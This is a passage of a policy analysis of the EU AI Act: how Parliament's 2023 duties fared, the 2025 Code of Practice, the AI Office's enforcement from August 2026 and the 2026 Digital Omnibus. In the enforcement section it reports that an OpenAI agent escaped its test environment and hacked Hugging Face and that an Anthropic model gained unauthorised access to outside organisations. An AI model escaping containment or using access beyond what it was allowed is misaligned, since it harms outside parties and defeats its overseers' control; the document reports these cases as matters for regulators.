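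Overlap with the Council's 2022 mandate fits the results at least as well. The mandate had clear, though postponed, counterparts to five of the 14 duties: risk management, data quality, cybersecurity, documentation and the ten-year rule. All five survived in some form, with an average score of 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the other nine. The four dropped duties had no close counterpart in the mandate. Its closest provision to corrigibility was a requirement for human oversight, which concerned people supervising a finished high-risk system. However, a duty could survive without overlap, since the summary of training data had no counterpart in the Council's rules on general-purpose AI and is the only duty with a full score.

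Public attention explains less, though it probably helped to keep rules for these models in the law. When the talks stalled in November, Amnesty International accused the three governments of jeopardising the Act, while six technology and industry organisations complained to the negotiators about unclear definitions and extra copyright requirements. The copyright summary survived, but safeguards against illegal content, which voters would understand much more easily than interpretability, did not. Negotiators may have thought that the Digital Services Act already dealt with illegal content, since the Presidency's draft recitals relied on that act's rules for the largest platforms. Those rules don't cover a developer that only sells access to a model.

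The European elections of June 2024 put the institutions under time pressure. Kohn and van Neerven estimated that they needed an agreement by about February, and the Spanish Presidency ended in December. The deadline helps to explain why Parliament accepted codes of practice, and why governments that disliked the deal still approved it, since reopening the talks might have delayed the law until after the elections. It can't explain why cybersecurity requirements survived for some models while quality management requirements survived for none. Kirpsza's end-of-term effect doesn't apply, because it concerns laws that passed quickly, and the AI Act took more than three years.

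There is little evidence that negotiators traded concessions on general-purpose AI for concessions on law enforcement, though the last trilogue covered both, along with ten other topics. The Presidency's note of January 2024 lists several exchanges, all within the law enforcement rules. For example, the Council kept its exceptions for the police and in return accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise high-risk systems in that field. The negotiators also settled general-purpose AI first. Still, the sources don't rule out a trade. The agreement on general-purpose AI was provisional, so either side could have linked it to what came later, and the Presidency, writing to its own governments, had no reason to list every concession.

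The interests of the companies affected may explain the overall result better than any of these factors, as in the environmental laws that Burns studied. The European companies that lobbied their governments in November wanted to avoid strict rules for their own models. A tier that initially covered a handful of mostly American models gave them much of what they wanted, while Parliament could still say that the law regulated the most dangerous systems.

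### Two views of the result

Parliament arguably won, compared with the alternatives in November. Three of the largest member states wanted no binding rules for models, and the Council's original mandate would have left the requirements to a later Commission act. The final law regulates the models themselves, whether or not anyone uses them in a high-risk system. This was Parliament's main idea in Article 28b. Developers can comply by following codes of practice or by showing the Commission that they meet their duties by other adequate means. If no adequate code is ready in time, the Commission can impose common rules.

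France, Germany and Italy wanted no sanctions at first, and they partly succeeded. The Commission cannot fine developers of general-purpose models in the first year after the rules start to apply. After that, the maximum fines match those for providers of high-risk systems.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, welcomed the deal but thought it asked far too little of most developers. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" because they covered little beyond transparency and copyright. He wanted every developer to have duties on cybersecurity, illegal content and safety testing. He argued that even models trained with about 10²⁴ operations carry risks that the law should not leave to self-regulation. He estimated that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded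 10²⁵ at the time, while GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard did not.

Hacker's main argument is about efficiency. If the law does not require developers to fix flaws in their models, every company that builds on a flawed model has to deal with the problem separately, and fixing it once at the source would be cheaper. He cites an analysis by The Future Society, which put compliance costs for models of around 10²⁴ operations at roughly 1 per cent of their total development costs. If that estimate is about right, fears that such rules would cripple European developers look exaggerated. However, the estimate comes from an organisation that favours regulation, and a company like Mistral would also have to account for delay and legal uncertainty.

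Genna disagrees about the baseline transparency duties for ordinary models. He calls them reasonable and doesn't think they should seriously hinder development. He worries more about the Commission's power to decide which models belong in the systemic-risk tier, which he thinks it could use as industrial policy. Parliament's mandate made the supervisor, the AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but in the final law it is part of the Commission.

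Some of what Hacker wanted was never in Parliament's mandate. Article 28b did not require outside testers, give researchers a right of access to models, or ban the open release of powerful models, which he recommended banning even for some trained with 10²³ operations. His complaint is accurate on cybersecurity, illegal content and testing for all models, because Parliament had adopted those duties and lost them. Models below the systemic-risk tier can also pose cybersecurity risks. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could help someone write malware, its developer would have no duty under Articles 53 to 55 to find out, unless the Commission had put the model in that tier.

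The Commission can still change the threshold by delegated act. Hacker wanted it lowered to 10²⁴ this way, which would have brought the models he named into the tier without a new law. The Commission could also raise it, and the regular updates that France obtained in February 2024 could go in either direction. If the threshold stays the same, the tier will grow as developers use more compute to train their models. But if they learn to build equally capable models with less compute, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

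## Safety requirements set after adoption

The AI Act requires developers in the systemic-risk tier to evaluate their models, but doesn't specify how or by whom the testing should be done. Since the Act was adopted, independent experts have answered many of these questions in a code of practice. Parliament and the Council have also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which went through its own trilogue. The Commission can change the threshold for the tier by delegated act, without a new law.

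### The Code of Practice

The Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with four working groups coordinated by the AI Office. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and public authorities contributed. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished more than two months late. Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the text.

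The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signing gives less protection than following an official European standard would. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. A signatory that ignores part of the Code hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. But the AI Office will probably judge developers' tests against the Code, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

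Two of the Code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the systemic-risk tier. It requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, assess each model before release, and hold it back if the risk is too high. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each company sets its own acceptable level of risk, which is a weakness, though setting it beforehand makes it harder to relax when a release date is close.

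### Which lost duties came back

Article 28b only suggested using independent experts, and the final Act doesn't require them. Under the Code, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a systemic-risk model unless they can show that it is about as safe as a model that already complies, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. To use the "similarly safe" exemption, a developer needs detailed information about both models, but it usually has this only for its own. The exemption will therefore mostly help companies that release new versions of models they have already had tested.

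The Code is stricter on independent experts than Parliament's text was. In 2023 Microsoft wanted governments to delete the reference to independent experts, but two years later it signed the Code, which requires them. A voluntary code covering only the most powerful models was presumably easier to accept than a law covering all models.

| Parliament's 2023 mandate | Final AI Act | Code of Practice |
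|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, as one suggested method | Not required | Required for the systemic-risk tier, with two exemptions |
| Corrigibility and interpretability | Dropped | Loss of control is one of the four risks to assess, systemic-risk tier only |
| Quality management system | Dropped | Written safety framework, assigned responsibilities and protection for staff who raise concerns, systemic-risk tier only |
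| Safeguards against illegal content | Dropped | Measures against output that infringes copyright |
| Testing of models below the tier | Dropped | Not included |
| Lower energy use | Dropped | Not included |

Some of these matches are loose. Assessing whether people might lose control of a model is different from making it corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. Copyright is also a small part of what Parliament meant by illegal content. The public will see little of the results, because signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only if a model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the EU market.

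Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act if they put their models on the EU market. But outside evaluation is in the Code and not in the Act, so the AI Office would find it harder to require it of them.

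### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission had played down the change beforehand, saying it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers.

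Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent formal letters with its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler thinks they were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

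In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can act on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

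According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The AI Office is therefore already asking companies about external evaluation, which the 2023 trilogue left out of their legal duties.

The AI Office may lack the legal authority to act. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent was in a test. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into another company's systems. If the narrower reading of the Act is right, the AI Office could have no authority over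 a developer's internal experiments, even when they harm outsiders.

Staffing also limits the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The Digital Omnibus now requires that the office get adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The enforcement steps known so far are requests for information, not fines or restrictions.

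### Changing the threshold by delegated act

The Commission can use delegated acts to change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, revise the criteria for putting other models in the systemic-risk tier, and update the lists of what developers must document. This power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each delegated act, and either can extend this period by another three. They can't amend the act, but either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object or revoke, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Council's threshold is 72 per cent of member states, which is higher than usual because it would not be voting on a Commission proposal.

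These voting rules make it much harder for a few governments to stop a safety requirement. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the AI Act. To stop a delegated act that lowered the threshold to 10²⁴, they would need 20 governments, including their own, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, or a majority in Parliament. But the Commission must first decide to make the change. If it decided to raise the threshold, the members of Parliament who fought for a low one would need one of the same majorities to stop it.

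The Commission appears not to have used this power on general-purpose AI so far, and the threshold is still 10²⁵. It has issued guidelines instead, which neither Parliament nor the Council can veto. Guidelines from July 2025 use 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for a model to count as general-purpose. Developers of smaller models will therefore usually have no duties under Articles 53 and 55. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but few developers are likely to challenge a minimum that exempts them from these duties.

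### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Parliament's plenary adopted its negotiating mandate on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal six weeks later, on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June.

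The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues, says the law was published "at the very last minute".

A four-column document from the Council of the EU, dated the day after the deal, makes it possible to compare the versions.

| | Commission proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Final law |
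|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Start of the bans | – | No separate date | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for existing systems to mark AI-generated content | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
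| Latest start of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Same | Same | Same |
| Product laws moved out of the Act's direct regime | None | All 12 | None | 1 (machinery) |
| Changes to Articles 51–55 | None | None | None | None |

### The ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude image. The Commission's proposal didn't ban them, but Parliament's and the Council's mandates both did. The four-column document doesn't show which of the two had the idea first, because it records only what each institution adopted.

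The timing suggests that Parliament and the Council were reacting to the same events. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the investigation concerned X's AI tool, Grok, and was carried out under the Digital Services Act. Parliament adopted its mandate in March. The Council's mandate must date from after 20 January, because it cites an opinion issued that day.

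Besides apps made for this purpose, the final ban covers the sale of general image generators that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get to produce such images and that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against this. For example, a company may sell a generator in the EU if it reliably refuses to undress a photo of a user's classmate, but not if it usually complies and the company has done little to prevent this. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

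The new rule works as a safety provision because a developer has to reduce a serious harm or keep its product off the market. It also restores a small part of what Parliament lost in 2023, when the trilogue dropped the duty to train generative models with safeguards against illegal content. The rule covers only two kinds of illegal content and applies to finished AI systems, not to models. But it has no compute threshold, so small developers must obey it too. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

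The negotiators weakened one part by replacing the "effective" safety measures required in both mandates with "reasonable and adequate" ones. The measures must still "reliably prevent" the images, so the change may matter little for an app with no safeguards. It gives more leeway to a company whose safeguards usually work but fail against determined users. An article in Parliament's mandate also stated that the ban wouldn't stop companies from developing the underlying capabilities, and the negotiators moved that point to a recital.

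### Later dates for high-risk systems

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started to apply 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready. They would have started no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament's mandate removed the link to a Commission decision, and the final law sets those two dates as the start. Companies now know when the rules start, but the rules can't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

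On the five-point scale adapted from Burns, a delay of 12 or 16 months scores 1 because it postpones an existing safety duty. The ban on nudification apps in the same law would score at least 4, so a single score for the whole Omnibus would hide this important difference.

Until December 2027, the delay almost reverses the division of duties in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Developers of language models must already document them and evaluate those in the systemic-risk tier. But a recruitment firm that uses a language model to rank job applicants doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

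The final law also clarifies what the recruitment firm can ask for if it turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The Council's 2022 text would similarly have let developers rule out high-risk uses.

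### What happened to the general-purpose AI rules

The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, and neither mandate had proposed to. Developers therefore kept all the duties that survived in 2023, and Parliament did not try to recover the ones it had lost. It probably could have tried, since the nudification ban was added even though the Commission had not proposed it. By then the Code of Practice covered outside evaluation for the largest models, which may have made reopening the issue in the Act seem unnecessary. The Code does not cover testing of smaller models.

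The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. It can still assess whether a code is adequate, and impose common rules if it is not. The AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems that law enforcement authorities provide. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

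### How the second trilogue compares with the research

The Omnibus is an extreme example of why the official record can't show which institution prevailed in negotiations. The European Parliament (2026) adopted a first-reading position identical to the final law, and according to a footnote, that position replaces the amendments of 26 March. Anyone who compared the position with the law would conclude that Parliament got everything it wanted.

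The four-column document could also lead researchers to understate Parliament's influence. Parliament's version of the nudification ban fills four rows, all marked "deleted" in the final-text column because negotiators based the ban on the Council's wording. A researcher who tracked each amendment separately might record four rejections, although Parliament got the ban it wanted. Tracing the wording to its source would also credit the Council. Comparing the two sides' positions would be more accurate, because it would show that they agreed on the main point before they met.

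That agreement fits what happened to Article 28b, where duties with a counterpart in the Council's mandate did better than the others. It is less clear whether Commission support matters. The ban succeeded without being in the Commission's proposal, but the Commission was investigating Grok by then and may well have supported the ban in the talks. The deadline for marking AI-generated content is a better test of the Commission's influence. The Commission and the Council had the same date, and Parliament wanted one three months earlier. The final law set the deadline two months earlier, so Parliament got two-thirds of the change it wanted even though both institutions had favoured the later date.

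This is more than research on the Council's bargaining advantage would suggest, perhaps partly because of what would have happened without a deal. In the simple bargaining model, Parliament is at a disadvantage because it dislikes existing law more than the Council does. Here existing law was the stricter option. If the talks had failed, the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would have applied from 2 August 2026, before companies and many authorities were ready, and the rules for AI in regulated products would have followed a year later. Governments that wanted a delay therefore needed a deal within a few months. Parliament wanted the delay too, so a threat to walk away wouldn't have been very credible, but it could hold out on smaller points. The Commission also wanted to drop the duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules.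 Parliament refused, and the final law kept the duty but shortened the registration form.

Parliament did much worse on product laws. Its mandate would have moved all 12 laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices out of the Act's direct regime and applied the AI requirements through those laws instead. Parliament got this only for machinery. Negotiators also gave the Commission, possibly in return, a new power that was in neither mandate. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where the Act's high-risk requirements may be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection. How much protection this removes will depend on what the Commission writes. As with the systemic-risk tier in 2023, the trilogue produced an important rule that no committee had debated in public.
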